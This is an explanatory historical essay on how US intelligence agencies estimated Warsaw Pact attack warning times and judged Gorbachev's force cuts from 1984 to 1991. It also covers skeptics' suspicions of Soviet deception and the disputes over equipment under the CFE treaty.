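The smallest attack the agencies considered in 1984 needed no preparation. A few Soviet divisions might have left their garrisons and attacked within about 24 hours, but they would have lacked the communications and supplies to keep going. The agencies saw little chance that the Pact would start a war this way. The larger attacks involved two, three or five fronts, and each additional front made the attack stronger but harder to hide.

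| Size of attack (1984 estimate) | Ground divisions | Shortest preparation | More realistic preparation | Time NATO would have after the first warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fronts | About 44 | 5 to 6 days | 7 to 10 days | At least 4 days |
| Three fronts | About 60 | 8 to 9 days | 10 to 12 days | At least 7 days |
| Five fronts | 85 to 90 | 15 days | Up to 21 days | At least 13 days |

The last column assumes that preparation takes the shortest time and that the agencies would report it within a day or two of its start. Troops already in East Germany and Czechoslovakia could form two fronts. A third needed the Polish army, and the other two had to come from the western Soviet Union.

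By September 1989 the agencies thought the General Staff wanted a bigger attack because it now rated NATO's defenses more highly. The most likely plan used five or six fronts, with four in the first wave and the rest following to carry the offensive beyond the Rhine into France. An attack with three fronts in the first wave remained possible in some circumstances.

### Mobilizing, moving and training

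Before any of these attacks, the Pact would have to bring its units up to strength. Soviet forces in Central Europe were about 170,000 men short of their wartime strength, and most divisions in the western Soviet Union had so few soldiers in peacetime that the agencies called them "not ready". Reservists would have to report to these divisions, collect their equipment and travel west through Poland or Czechoslovakia. Meanwhile, commanders would set up wartime headquarters and bring supplies forward.

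The reservists would then need to train together before attacking a prepared defense. The agencies left this training out of their 1984 figures, although they noted that low-strength units would need about 30 days if it were included, plus time to move. In 1989 they calculated preparation times with and without training, for the Pact's forces before the cuts and as they would be afterwards.

| Days of preparation | 1984 estimate, no training | Before the cuts, no training | Before the cuts, with training | After the cuts, no training | After the cuts, with training |
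|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fronts in the first wave | 10 to 12 | 7 to 14 | 14 to 21 | 9 to 16 | 35 to 45 |
| Four fronts in the first wave | Not estimated | 14 to 21 | 28 to 35 | 18 to 25 | 40 to 50 |

Gorbachev's cuts explain only part of this increase. In December 1989 Paul Wolfowitz, the Pentagon's policy chief, testified about the new estimate to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that NATO could now expect at least five weeks' warning, up from a presumed 10 to 14 days. But the agencies had already raised their figure for the most likely attack to four or five weeks before counting any of the cuts, which added only about two weeks. They gave three reasons for the earlier rise: Soviet planners thought NATO was stronger, Soviet units' peacetime readiness had changed, and the agencies understood better how the Soviet army would prepare for war.

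The cuts had a larger effect on the three-front attack, which would now take three weeks longer to prepare. Before the cuts, the Pact could have mounted it mostly with troops already in Eastern Europe. The agencies thought Soviet planners would now want reinforcements from the western Soviet Union equal to about two fronts, and that most of those divisions would consist largely of untrained reservists. Attacking with three fronts instead of four would save about five days, down from two weeks before the cuts, so the General Staff would have had little reason to choose the weaker attack.

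If the Soviets attacked without training first, the cuts would add only two days to their preparation with three fronts and four days with four. The agencies thought Soviet commanders would consider this highly risky because their reservists would be unpracticed, but they could not rule out that Moscow might feel compelled to try it. A cautious NATO planner should therefore have worked with 18 days for the main attack, and perhaps fewer, even though the agencies' best guess was 40 to 50.

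The agencies concluded that the cuts also left the Soviet army with little chance of succeeding in an attack at 24 to 48 hours' notice, because it would first have to bring in tank-heavy forces from the western Soviet Union. They had described its ability to launch such an attack as "already limited" before the cuts, so Moscow was giving up an option its generals would probably never have used.

The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Unable to Launch Quick Attack, Secret U.S. Study Finds* described a classified study for the US defense secretary that treated both a standing-start attack and an attack after two weeks of mobilization as outdated scenarios. Because of these scenarios, Western governments had kept their forces at high readiness for a decade, at great expense. The study estimated that NATO would probably have 33 to 44 days of warning, about a week less than the time needed to prepare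 four fronts. Some of the difference may be time that NATO would lose before it recognized the preparations.

In November 1989 the agencies thought the Soviet General Staff would still have medium to high confidence in a deep offensive in Central Europe if it had enough time to prepare. But the offensive would need so many of the divisions in the western Soviet Union that the army would struggle to fight in other regions as well.

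### How long the ammunition would last

The agencies also revised their estimate of how long the Pact could sustain an offensive once a war had started. In 1985 they had believed that its supplies in Central Europe could support one for 60 to 90 days, whatever happened at the front. In February 1989 they judged that this depended on how quickly NATO's line broke. If Pact troops broke through in three days and reached their first objectives within about two weeks, their ammunition would still last 60 to 90 days. If the breakthrough took about a week, it would last 60 to 75 days. If the breakthrough took two weeks, or NATO closed an earlier gap, it would last 30 to 45 days.

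Breaking through a prepared defense takes more ammunition than pursuing a defeated army, so each extra day of heavy fighting at the start shortened the rest of the campaign. The agencies expected the Soviet army either to bring more ammunition from its reserves elsewhere or to change its plans.

The agencies made these calculations separately from their estimates of warning time, but the two are connected. Divisions with fewer tank regiments would probably have taken longer to break through, which made the 30-to-45-day case more likely. An attack after only 18 days, with untrained reservists, would have been especially likely to stall and would have left the least time to bring up more ammunition. Soviet planners would therefore probably have rejected the quicker attack, although it remained possible.

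### What the agencies assumed

The longer warning times depended on NATO keeping its forces at their existing size, as the agencies noted in the September memorandum and again in a later annex. If NATO cut its forces unilaterally, Soviet planners would need fewer divisions to expect success and could prepare them sooner. A NATO government that cut its army because it expected six weeks' warning might therefore have shortened that warning.

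The agencies also assumed that the East European armies would fight. These armies supplied nearly half of the Pact's first wave in Central Europe, and the Soviet Union could hardly attack without them. Under a wartime command statute, Moscow could send orders to allied units without consulting their governments again. In 1984 the agencies thought military discipline would make most of those units obey, at least at first. But the orders still had to pass through each country's general staff, so the system depended on that country's leaders cooperating. If they refused, preparations would take much longer, and NATO would have more warning than the agencies estimated.

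The agencies' third assumption was that Moscow could not quickly bring back what it had withdrawn and would have to use "not ready" divisions instead. If Moscow had secretly kept some of the withdrawn divisions together, fully manned and close to the Polish border, the agencies' estimates of its preparation time would have been too long. The withdrawn tanks that had gone to understrength Soviet units strengthened them but did not help their reservists train faster.

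All of the figures started from normal peacetime conditions, which may be their least realistic feature. In 1984 the agencies had admitted that such figures had "little relevance in a crisis", because the Pact would probably raise its readiness gradually over weeks or months of tension and complete some preparations before the final rush began. The agencies expected to notice a large call-up of reservists or a sudden change in training, and to recognize the final stage within 24 hours, but they conceded that deception could shorten the time available. The difference between the figures before and after the cuts is therefore more reliable than any single figure.

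### Warning time and intentions

Officials who disagreed about whether Gorbachev was sincere could still use warning time to judge whether the Soviet army could attack and how quickly a hostile successor could restore the threat. A new leader could abandon the defensive doctrine almost immediately, but he would need weeks to fill the divisions and move them west, and Western intelligence would be watching for those preparations.

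A CFE agreement would make the change harder to reverse. The agencies expected that if the treaty gave both alliances equal forces, Moscow would have to rebuild major forces before it could attack across the whole region. They thought Moscow could get around this by spending its savings on a smaller army with modern weapons and more of its soldiers in place. Such an army could attack for limited aims with about as little warning as before. They did not think Soviet planners would find this attractive, because any gains would be too small to justify the risk of nuclear war.

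The CIA estimate of 1984 defined "warning of war" as telling policymakers that a state intended war, or was following a course that made war much more likely. "Warning of attack" meant telling them that the state also planned to strike in the near future. The agencies were confident that they could track the Pact's readiness, but thought that they might agree about its intentions only very late, and that those intentions might become clear only when war began.

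Western intelligence analysts had recently been unable to say firmly in advance whether Soviet troops would cross the border into Afghanistan or Poland. In 1979 they warned twice that the Soviet Union might be willing to intervene in Afghanistan, and their third warning, on 25 December, said that the invasion had probably begun. In December 1980 they warned that the Soviet Union was preparing its forces to intervene in Poland, and in April 1981 they wrote that Soviet leaders had become convinced that intervention was necessary, but the Soviet Union did not invade.

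Even six weeks of Soviet preparations would not have given NATO six weeks to prepare, because sixteen governments would first have had to act on ambiguous evidence, knowing that mobilization was expensive and might provoke the war they feared. The intelligence agencies expected strong pressure to ignore the early signs. The real benefit of the cuts was that a government that hesitated for a week would have suffered far less if the attacker needed 40 days to prepare than if it needed 10.

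### Eastern Europe overtakes the calculation

The September memorandum used information up to 28 September 1989. The Berlin Wall opened six weeks later, and it was soon untenable to assume that the East European armies would fight. By April 1990, with Soviet troops due to leave Czechoslovakia and Hungary, the agencies thought Moscow could no longer count on the East European armies. Soviet reinforcements would also have had to cross countries where the governments controlled the railways and the public might resist.

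The agencies repeated the September figure of 40 to 50 days instead of calculating new preparation times, but now called it warning time. They said that political change would probably increase it. They admitted that events had moved too quickly to assess the consequences fully, but concluded that the Pact was no longer a "significant offensive threat" to NATO. They also expected that under a CFE agreement, Soviet planners would not think they could mount the old offensive even after mobilizing everything west of the Urals.

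Fischer's *At Cold War's End* notes that many American forecasts from these years proved too cautious within six months or a year. Estimates of warning time fit that pattern. In March 1990 the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported a Pentagon assessment that NATO might have as many as 70 days' warning. By August, *U.S. Sees Year's Warning of Potential Soviet Attack* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reported that American military planners expected one to two years' warning once Soviet troops had left Eastern Europe. The planners were now estimating how long Moscow would need to rebuild an invasion force and push it back through countries that had asked Soviet troops to leave.

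## Why did skeptics suspect deception, and how well did their case hold up?

The longer warning times could reassure NATO only if the Soviet army did not intend to reverse the cuts. Some Western officials and analysts thought that the army did intend to reverse them, or that Soviet leaders had announced the whole change for show. Kipp records that some responses to the defensive doctrine of 1987 dismissed it as propaganda, while others were hopeful but waited for action. The director of the DIA wrote his doubts into the February 1989 US estimate, and a retired air attaché and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, made the skeptics' case in public.

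The Defense Department also addressed the public through *Soviet Military Power*, an illustrated booklet it had issued almost every year since 1981. The 1988 edition was subtitled *An Assessment of the Threat* and the 1989 edition *Prospects for Change*, so by then the department was at least prepared to discuss the possibility of change.

### Old promises and new words

William Scott, a retired colonel who had served twice as an attaché in Moscow, set out the skeptics' case publicly and in full in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the USSR's "Defensive" Doctrine* in March 1988, nine months before Gorbachev's United Nations speech. Scott noted that earlier Soviet leaders had also promised that nobody need fear them. They had then crushed the Hungarian rising of 1956, provoked crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962, and invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979.

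The last two invasions also showed that the Soviet army could achieve surprise, and Kipp thought this had fed Western fears of a sudden attack. He mentions that the leading Soviet authority on "military stratagem", the art of deceiving an enemy, was General Lobov, who in 1989 gave the visiting members of Congress a misleading account of tank divisions' artillery.

These precedents are weaker than they look as evidence about NATO. In Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, Moscow used force to keep friendly governments in power or under control, and never attacked a NATO member. Scott also left out the occasions when Soviet leaders held back, such as the Polish crisis of 1980–81. His list gave good reason to expect Moscow to send in troops if its allies' Communist governments began to fall, but Moscow sent none when they fell in 1989. Soviet troops did use force in the Baltic republics in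 January 1991, but Moscow regarded those republics as part of the Soviet Union.

Scott had better evidence about how the Soviets described their doctrine. In 1971, a Soviet officers' handbook and a book from the Soviet Academy of Sciences both called it "offensive in character". In 1981, four years before Gorbachev took power, the second edition of the Academy's book replaced "offensive" with "defensive". A book for officers published in 1987 explained that only the political side of doctrine was defensive. Officers still learned that they must attack once a war had begun, and Soviet writers still quoted Lenin's remark that leaders who promised never to act offensively would be fools and criminals.

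Soviet forces kept growing after Moscow reworded its doctrine as defensive in 1981. According to the April 1990 memorandum that the CIA later published, the number of Soviet attack helicopters in the Atlantic-to-the-Urals zone rose by more than 60 percent between 1981 and 1985. Analysts in early 1988 had therefore already seen Moscow make such a claim without any effect on its army.

Scott thought "reasonable sufficiency" was equally old. Brezhnev had told a party congress in 1966 that Soviet firepower was "fully sufficient" to crush any aggressor, and in 1977 he called it absurd to suggest that the Soviet Union had more than it needed for defense. Lev Semeyko, a retired Soviet colonel, wrote in August 1987 that the new concept was meant for the future, and he did not expect the Soviet Union to apply it fully until all countries had given up nuclear weapons.

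Scott also saw little of the promised openness. Foreigners could no longer subscribe to two major Soviet military journals, and he thought travel restrictions had hardly changed since the late 1950s. He concluded that the policy of openness was so far mainly *pokazuka*, Russian for something done for show.

Scott concluded less than his tone suggested. He wrote that the new expressions did not indicate any "immediate change" in Soviet forces, and that real change should appear in military doctrine and forces. At the time he was right. But by the same test, the next two years brought evidence of real change, as the army disbanded divisions and took the tank regiments out of its motorized rifle divisions in East Germany. The Soviet Union also allowed far more inspection than Scott had expected. Kipp, writing two years after him, called the acceptance of intrusive inspections a profound break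 with earlier Soviet positions.

### What the DIA's director disputed

The DIA's director recorded two dissents in the February 1989 estimate. In the first, he thought large unilateral cuts in Soviet military spending, beyond those already announced, were less likely than the majority believed, especially in the longer term. He also thought the "elements of continuity" in Soviet policy mattered as much for American defense planning as the changes.

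His second dissent concerned motive. The majority believed that Gorbachev had promoted sufficiency mainly to strengthen his control over defense spending. The director agreed that Moscow wanted to escape the cost of an unlimited arms race, but he thought its main aims were to prepare for arms reduction proposals, raise Western hopes of large cuts and undermine support for NATO modernization. He predicted that if Gorbachev had not achieved his minimum goals by the mid-1990s, the Soviet Union would most likely return to its old, expensive way of building up its forces.

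The majority shared much of this reading. They wrote that in the long term, the chance to slow NATO's modernization probably mattered more to Moscow than the money the cuts would save directly. They expected Moscow to use diplomacy, unilateral gestures and "active measures" (covert influence operations) to persuade Western voters to spend less on defense, and to try to weaken the American and Canadian position in NATO. They also expected strong opposition within the Soviet defense establishment to any further large unilateral cuts, unless Gorbachev could show that NATO was cutting too.

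The disagreement was therefore mainly about which aim came first and how long the policy would last. The majority thought sufficiency would probably be a lasting feature of Soviet policy by the end of the century. The director thought its future would depend mostly on how the West responded and on progress in arms control. His dissent was therefore awkward to use as a reason for NATO to wait, because if he was right, refusing to respond would have made Moscow more likely to return to its old policy.

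His prediction about the mid-1990s was never tested, because the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. His caution about further cuts held up less well. By the spring of 1990 Moscow had agreed to withdraw completely from Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and in Vienna it was proposing much deeper cuts than those of 1988. He was not strictly wrong, because his dissent was about unilateral cuts in spending and these were mostly agreements with other governments. But an official who relied on his view would have expected much less change than occurred.

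### Would six divisions have been enough for propaganda?

The majority's best argument that the cuts were more than a gesture was their size. They wrote that withdrawing six tank divisions from Central Europe would have been enough if Gorbachev had wanted only a political or propaganda effect.

A Soviet deputy foreign minister said in January 1989 that those six divisions had about 2,000 tanks. Gorbachev had promised to remove five times as many from the Atlantic-to-the-Urals zone, along with artillery and aircraft. Soviet spokesmen also said that more than half of the 500,000 troops would come from the eastern and southern Soviet Union. Unlike the withdrawal of tank divisions from East Germany, the closing of a garrison in Siberia would hardly have mattered to West German voters.

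The agencies offered no evidence for their judgment of how much was enough, and a skeptic could answer that in February 1989 most of the cuts were still only promises. A government that intends to break its word can promise to cut 10,000 tanks as easily as 2,000. The agencies' argument became much stronger as the army carried out the less visible cuts. By January 1990 they had counted 26 divisions disbanded or deactivated, seven of them outside the Atlantic-to-the-Urals zone, though some of the reductions there followed the withdrawal from Afghanistan.

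Even so, the argument shows only that propaganda was not the sole purpose. A government could make real cuts to influence NATO, and the agencies thought this was part of what Gorbachev was doing. They estimated in September 1989 that a CFE agreement could save Moscow 15 to 18 billion rubles a year, about 15 percent of its investment and operating spending. Giving up some tanks first to get that agreement would have made sense.

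The skeptics were probably right, then, that the unilateral cuts were partly bait. But the treaty Moscow wanted was a poor one for a state seeking a military advantage. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), it would have required the Soviet Union to cut its 1989 forces by 60 percent, while NATO would cut by less than 5 percent.

### Spending and new weapons

The skeptics' strongest evidence in early 1989 came from the agencies' own figures. Soviet defense spending had grown by about 3 percent a year in real terms since 1985, and the agencies had not yet seen any major weapons program shrink or slow down because of Gorbachev's economic policy. Scott cited Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, who had said that the Soviets built weapons whether or not the United States did.

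The agencies replied that Gorbachev had first tried to make the defense industry more efficient and had decided only in 1988 to cut its funding. Spending would therefore have risen until that year whether or not the later decision was sincere. Three or four years of 3 percent annual growth would have made the budget 9 to 13 percent larger. The announced cut of 14.2 percent would then have left spending slightly below its 1985 level, if Soviet officials and American analysts were measuring the same thing. Moscow's secrecy about its defense budget made this difficult to check.

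The agencies expected the exact level of Soviet military spending to remain uncertain, but weapons were easier to count. They predicted that if Gorbachev was serious, they would soon see fairly clear signs of broad cuts in weapons procurement. One such sign came in 1989, when tank production fell.

The agencies still expected the Soviet Union to produce more weapons than any other country until the end of the century. They forecast a new tank by the mid-1990s, new infantry vehicles, bombers that would be hard to detect on radar, and larger aircraft carriers. They also thought senior officers supported Gorbachev's plan to modernize industry because a better civilian economy would eventually give them better weapons. They wrote that until the mid-1990s the military would accept "the promises of future benefits" and not press for large numbers of expensive new weapons.

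Soviet officers had a reason to tolerate a smaller army now if they expected a more modern one later, which supported the skeptics' argument that Moscow wanted a breathing space. The majority accepted that the officers had this motive, but still expected the army to buy fewer weapons than it retired and thought renewed growth of the ground forces highly unlikely before 2000. A small modern army might have been dangerous, but it could not have carried out the old plan to occupy Western Europe.

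### Equipment beyond the Urals

The skeptics also argued that Moscow could reverse the cuts. Nothing obliged it to keep its unilateral promises, and the army was storing many of the withdrawn tanks after its spokesmen had talked of destroying them. The CFE treaty was supposed to solve this problem. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces and 30,000 armored combat vehicles between the Atlantic and the Urals, and would have to destroy or convert the rest. But the limits applied only to equipment in that zone, and the obligation to destroy began when the governments signed, so Moscow could keep a tank by moving it east of the Urals before then.

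Some skeptics saw early that the unilateral withdrawal might be a way to shelter tanks from the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow Arms for Arms Control*, published during the talks, included this argument. The figures that Moscow gave in 1990 showed how much equipment had dropped out of the treaty count. They appear in a history of the treaty republished by the Federation of American Scientists. The totals and reductions below are recalculated from the figures in that history, because its own totals and reductions contain small arithmetical errors.

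| Soviet holdings between the Atlantic and the Urals | Tanks | Artillery | Armored combat vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1988 | 41,580 | 42,400 | 57,800 | 141,780 |
| August 1990 | 24,898 | 18,300 | 32,320 | 75,518 |
| November 1990 | 20,694 | 13,828 | 29,348 | 63,870 |
| Reduction over the whole period | 20,886 (50%) | 28,572 (67%) | 28,452 (49%) | 77,910 (55%) |

The army had moved more than 57,000 of these items east of the Urals, according to the history on the Federation of American Scientists site. The Soviet Union said it had destroyed or exported another 10,900 and converted 8,900 lightly armored carriers into types the treaty did not limit.

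About 85 percent of the reduction had taken place by August 1990, so it was not mainly a last-minute rush before the November signing. But it was probably fast. American analysts had found only 3,260 tanks gone from the zone by January 1990. If they were right, about 13,400 more disappeared from the count in the next seven months. The treaty was taking shape in those months, but Soviet troops were also beginning to leave Hungary and Czechoslovakia, so the timing alone does not establish the motive.

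The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) attributed the transfers to Gorbachev's unilateral cuts, the withdrawal agreements with East European governments, and the Soviet defense establishment's wish to avoid destroying the equipment. Administration officials had told the committee in 1990 that the treaty would make the Soviet Union destroy about 100,000 items, but the actual requirement was about 23,000.

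The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control*, written shortly before the treaty was signed, argued that Moscow seemed likely to destroy less than half of the roughly 80,000 weapons NATO had expected. US officials had said much the same in October 1990, and President Bush knew this when he signed the treaty.

The transfers broke no rule, since most took place before the treaty existed. They also removed far more equipment from the zone than Gorbachev had promised in 1988, with Soviet figures showing reductions of twice as many tanks and more than three times as much artillery. A NATO commander worried about a sudden attack would much rather have a Soviet tank in Siberia than in East Germany, but anyone worried about the next ten years would much rather see it scrapped.

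The committee considered a violation militarily significant if it involved about 20,000 hidden items, enough for some 25 divisions. By that measure, the army had sent enough equipment beyond the Urals for about 70 divisions. But the army needed soldiers to use the equipment, and it was shrinking. The Senate report, in the part reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, cites General John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander, who judged that the Soviets would need months to mobilize and train forces with these stocks before they even began preparing an attack. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said NATO would keep the advantage even in the worst imaginable case of cheating.

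The skeptics' most serious accusation, that Moscow had lied about its numbers, mostly did not hold up. The governments exchanged data in Vienna on 18 November 1990, the day before they signed the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. US officials soon told Bush that the Soviet figures were too low by 20,000 to 40,000 items, including 6,000 to 11,000 tanks. Soviet diplomats answered that the army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks and sent another 8,000 to Asian units or depots. They said General Moiseyev had described many of these movements at a Pentagon press conference in October, and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had sent Secretary of State James Baker detailed figures on 13 October.

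In January 1991 American intelligence analysts reduced their estimate of the discrepancy to 2,000 to 3,000 items. They had struggled to track equipment leaving the zone the previous autumn because much of it came from disbanded units or covered storage. These gaps in Western tracking accounted for most of the discrepancy in the original accusation.

### Three divisions join the navy

A smaller maneuver caused a much larger crisis when Moscow reassigned forces to other services and claimed that they did not count under the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet data books showed that the High Command had transferred three motorized rifle divisions from the army to the navy, and that other equipment now belonged to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the country's long-range nuclear missiles.

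| Equipment Moscow left out | Tanks | Armored combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Coastal defense | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | None listed | 1,791 | None listed |

The history places the three divisions in the naval infantry, but the 120 tanks there would not have equipped even one of them. Coastal defense had 813 tanks, almost exactly the number in three divisions of the old type, so the divisions probably went there. Including smaller amounts held by other organizations, such as civil defense, the total was 6,289 items, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

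Soviet diplomats argued that the negotiators had excluded naval forces from the newly signed treaty. The United States, its allies and every East European member of the Warsaw Pact disagreed. The treaty's third article listed the exceptions to its limits, and ground weapons that belonged to a navy were not among them.

In December 1990 the American negotiator, James Woolsey, flew to Moscow to see Yazov, the defense minister. Yazov refused to change anything, and Woolsey told him that the United States would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body!" On 14 February 1991 the Soviet Union submitted revised data that still omitted the disputed equipment. Baker announced the same day that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. The Los Angeles Times (1991) had reported a day earlier that the White House supported Baker. When Baker met the new Soviet foreign minister in March, he pointed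 out that 22 countries had signed and only one had changed the rules.

In May Gorbachev sent Moiseyev to Washington. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, Gorbachev had ordered him not to return without a solution, while Yazov had told him, in effect, that he would give up the divisions' exemption only over Yazov's dead body. Moiseyev brought a compromise, and the governments approved a settlement in June.

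The divisions stayed in the navy, but their equipment would count. The Soviet Union accepted additional cuts of 933 tanks, 1,725 armored vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, equal to everything in the naval units. It would make half of the tank and artillery cuts inside the zone and half beyond the Urals. The Strategic Rocket Forces could keep up to 1,701 armored vehicles outside the limits. American officials accepted this partly because they wanted Soviet nuclear weapons well guarded if the country became unstable. Foreign inspectors could not visit the naval units as declared sites but could request challenge inspections, which Moscow could refuse if it gave reasons.

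Moscow also promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of the pieces of equipment already beyond the Urals by the end of 1995, including 6,000 tanks, and to do it where satellites could see. It said it would not turn the rest into a strategic reserve or store it so that it could return quickly. The Soviet Union's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* explained that the stored equipment would gradually replace worn-out weapons. The pledge was politically but not legally binding, and it covered only about a quarter of what the army had moved. Still, the Soviet Union had been under no obligation to destroy any of it, so the skeptics' objections had won NATO a better result than the treaty alone.

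### Deception, hedging and bargaining

A skeptic in 1991 could cite both episodes as proof that Moscow had never meant what it said, but deception was only one of three possible explanations, and each would call for a different Western response. Soviet leaders might have been deceiving the West about their forces. The General Staff might have been hedging, saving what it could in case relations worsened again. Or the leadership might have been bargaining, taking an extreme position so that it could later make concessions in exchange for something.

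Deception requires hiding something. The Soviet government could keep secrets, as it was doing with a biological weapons program in these years, but it told Washington in advance about the transfers beyond the Urals and listed the naval divisions in its own data books. Western governments learned about the reassignment from Moscow. The most misleading Soviet statement came in early October 1990, when Oleg Grinevsky, the chief Soviet negotiator, told other diplomats that the Soviet Union would have 1,600 units and sites open to routine inspection. Its data in November listed fewer than 1,000, and that figure determined how many inspections it had to accept. Grinevsky may have been deceiving his colleagues, but the High Command had probably not told him what it was doing.

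Hedging explains more of the evidence than deception does. Officers who had spent their careers building up a huge stock of weapons had good reason to send them to Siberia rather than destroy them. The three divisions are harder to explain any other way. Their 813 tanks made up about 4 percent of those the Soviet Union still declared in the zone, too few to matter in a war with NATO, and the attempt to exempt them put the whole treaty at risk. A government planning deception would not have taken such a risk for so little, but a defense minister determined not to give up another division might have.

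Some Western observers suspected something worse, that the High Command wanted to stop ratification and keep Soviet forces as they were. Yazov's six-month refusal to change his position also fits that suspicion. Under either explanation, the officers resisted until Gorbachev overruled them, as they had over the unilateral cuts in 1988.

Bargaining explains the 1988 cuts better than the 1991 dispute. Gorbachev hoped that the unilateral cuts would bring him a treaty, and the DIA's director was right to say so. In 1991, Moscow held out for half a year and then agreed to offset every item in the naval units. It kept only the exemption for the Strategic Rocket Forces and some protection from inspection. If Moscow had planned the dispute to win concessions, it gained little from it.

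If the General Staff was the main source of the trouble, the West had less reason to doubt Gorbachev's sincerity and more reason to worry about how long he would control his army. The skeptics' warning that a successor might reverse the cuts was therefore sounder than their suspicion of deception. In August 1991, two months after the settlement, Yazov joined an attempt to remove Gorbachev from power, which failed within three days.

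## How did official judgments change, and where did agencies and allies differ?

In November 1987 the US intelligence agencies thought it very unlikely that anyone would remove Gorbachev within two or three years, and they did not expect large cuts in Soviet forces. They then revised their view of the Soviet army several times. By the spring of 1990 they accepted that the cuts were real, but the CIA had come to doubt that Gorbachev could control the events he had set off.

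| Date | What the agencies expected of Soviet forces | What they thought of Soviet doctrine and aims |
|---|---|---|
| November 1987 | Slower growth in defense spending, perhaps a small cut | Traditional aims, pursued with more flexible tactics |
| November 1988 | Negotiated cuts on both sides; perhaps a few troops out of Hungary | Reorganization meant to prepare units for a long conventional war |
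| February 1989 | The most significant changes since Khrushchev; 25 years of ground force growth over | Economic motive first; still committed to the offensive |
| April 1989 | Further cuts in defense spending | Analysts split over whether the change would last |
| April 1990 | Cuts on schedule, with the withdrawal nearly doubled | "Consistent with" a move toward a defensive doctrine |

### November 1987: large cuts only with deep reform

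The CIA's *Whither Gorbachev* (1987) was the agencies' first joint assessment of Gorbachev's reforms. The agencies thought the reforms could change Soviet policies and institutions more than anything since Stalin's measures of the late 1920s, but did not expect them to go that far. They thought the most likely outcome was a "rejuvenation" of the existing system, with more competent officials, more investment in industry and a few limited reforms. They put the chance of "systemic reform", which would give market forces and some dissent a real place while the party kept control, at "perhaps less than one in three". They considered a return to harsher central rule even less likely, and the chance of democratic socialism "virtually nil".

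The agencies' forecast for the Soviet military depended on which of these futures came about. Under rejuvenation, they expected the military to escape most of the changes and the economy to pay for further growth in weapons programs. They thought sizable cuts to the forces facing NATO were more likely under systemic reform, but expected even those to come through negotiation. They did not mention large unilateral cuts in their key judgments. They thought Gorbachev might trade some military advantages for equal gains, but would refuse any step that gave up ground Moscow had won.

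Two agency heads disagreed with parts of the estimate. The DIA's director doubted that Gorbachev could reduce defense spending in the period it covered, but fourteen months later Gorbachev announced a large cut. The director of the National Security Agency thought the majority had mistaken the purpose of the reforms. He believed Gorbachev wanted above all to revive the party, which had lost control over its local officials under Brezhnev, and that the collapse of party authority in Poland may have alarmed Moscow as much as the backward Soviet economy did. If he was right, the economic case for cutting the army was weaker than the majority believed.

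The majority had linked large cuts to successful reform, but the cuts came when reform was failing. In February 1989 the agencies explained that Gorbachev had turned to the defense budget because four years of effort had not revived economic growth. The signs of deep reform they had listed in 1987 would not have helped anyone predict this, because they all concerned the economy and public debate: how much output the ministries dictated, whether firms could set prices, the number of private businesses, and how far open discussion spread.

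The agencies also expected reform in Moscow to cause unrest in Eastern Europe and force the Soviet Union to crack down there again. They were right about the unrest, but the Soviet Union did not crack down.

### November 1988: why give away what you can trade?

The agencies issued a special estimate on arms control in Europe two weeks before Gorbachev's United Nations speech. Their main judgment was that Moscow would prefer mutual cuts because "it makes more sense to trade force reductions" (National Security Archive, 2018). They acknowledged that the Soviets might make a unilateral gesture for political effect, such as withdrawing some troops from Hungary. They also warned that Moscow might reorganize its units to make them better at prolonged conventional war and present the change as a reduction.

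This was a reasonable reading of Soviet interests. A government with more tanks than its rival would normally want something in return for giving them up, and the Soviets had asked for it in every earlier proposal. The warning about reorganization was also partly right, since the tank divisions that withdrew from East Germany in 1989 left most of their infantry and guns behind. But the Soviets did withdraw the tanks without a treaty, which the agencies had not expected.

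The agencies also wrote that an agreement acceptable to Moscow could take years and might prove impossible. The National Security Archive says that events made this judgment obsolete within days. That seems too harsh, since the governments signed the CFE treaty almost exactly two years later. The agencies were roughly right about how long a treaty would take, but wrong to think that Gorbachev would wait for one.

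### Why nobody forecast the December cuts

One reason the agencies missed Gorbachev's unilateral cuts is that there was very little to see. According to the National Security Archive, he decided on the cuts in late October 1988 with a small circle of advisers. He told the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, on 3 November, but left out the figures. The agencies issued their special estimate about a month after his decision. Satellites and military missions could count tanks in East Germany, but only a source very close to Gorbachev could have reported a decision that no unit had yet begun to carry out.

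The agencies had reasons other than secrecy for considering such a decision so improbable. Douglas MacEachin, the head of the CIA's Soviet office, gave one when he told senators that a forecast of the real figure would have sounded crazy.

In the same closed session, he said the government had spent huge sums studying political instability around the world but had never really looked at the Soviet Union as a place where pressure for political change might be building. As far as he knew, no such study existed. If one had, he said, his office could not have published it, because people would have called for his head. He added, "And I wouldn't have published it."

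An official defending his office might exaggerate how hostile his readers were, but he had no reason to invent that last admission. It suggests that fear of ridicule was only part of the problem. The analysts themselves had also accepted the limits on what a sensible forecast could say, so nobody had to suppress bold forecasts.

In the mid-1990s, after newspapers and politicians had accused the CIA of missing the Soviet decline, MacEachin gave a more favorable account of his office's work. He argued in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* that the office had seen where Gorbachev was heading. During Gorbachev's first year or so, it tried to record a dissent from a 1986 estimate of Soviet long-range nuclear forces, arguing that the predicted buildup would cost more than Gorbachev's economic plans allowed. In June 1988 it reported a good chance of a significant unilateral cut in Soviet defense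 spending, and Gorbachev announced one seven months later.

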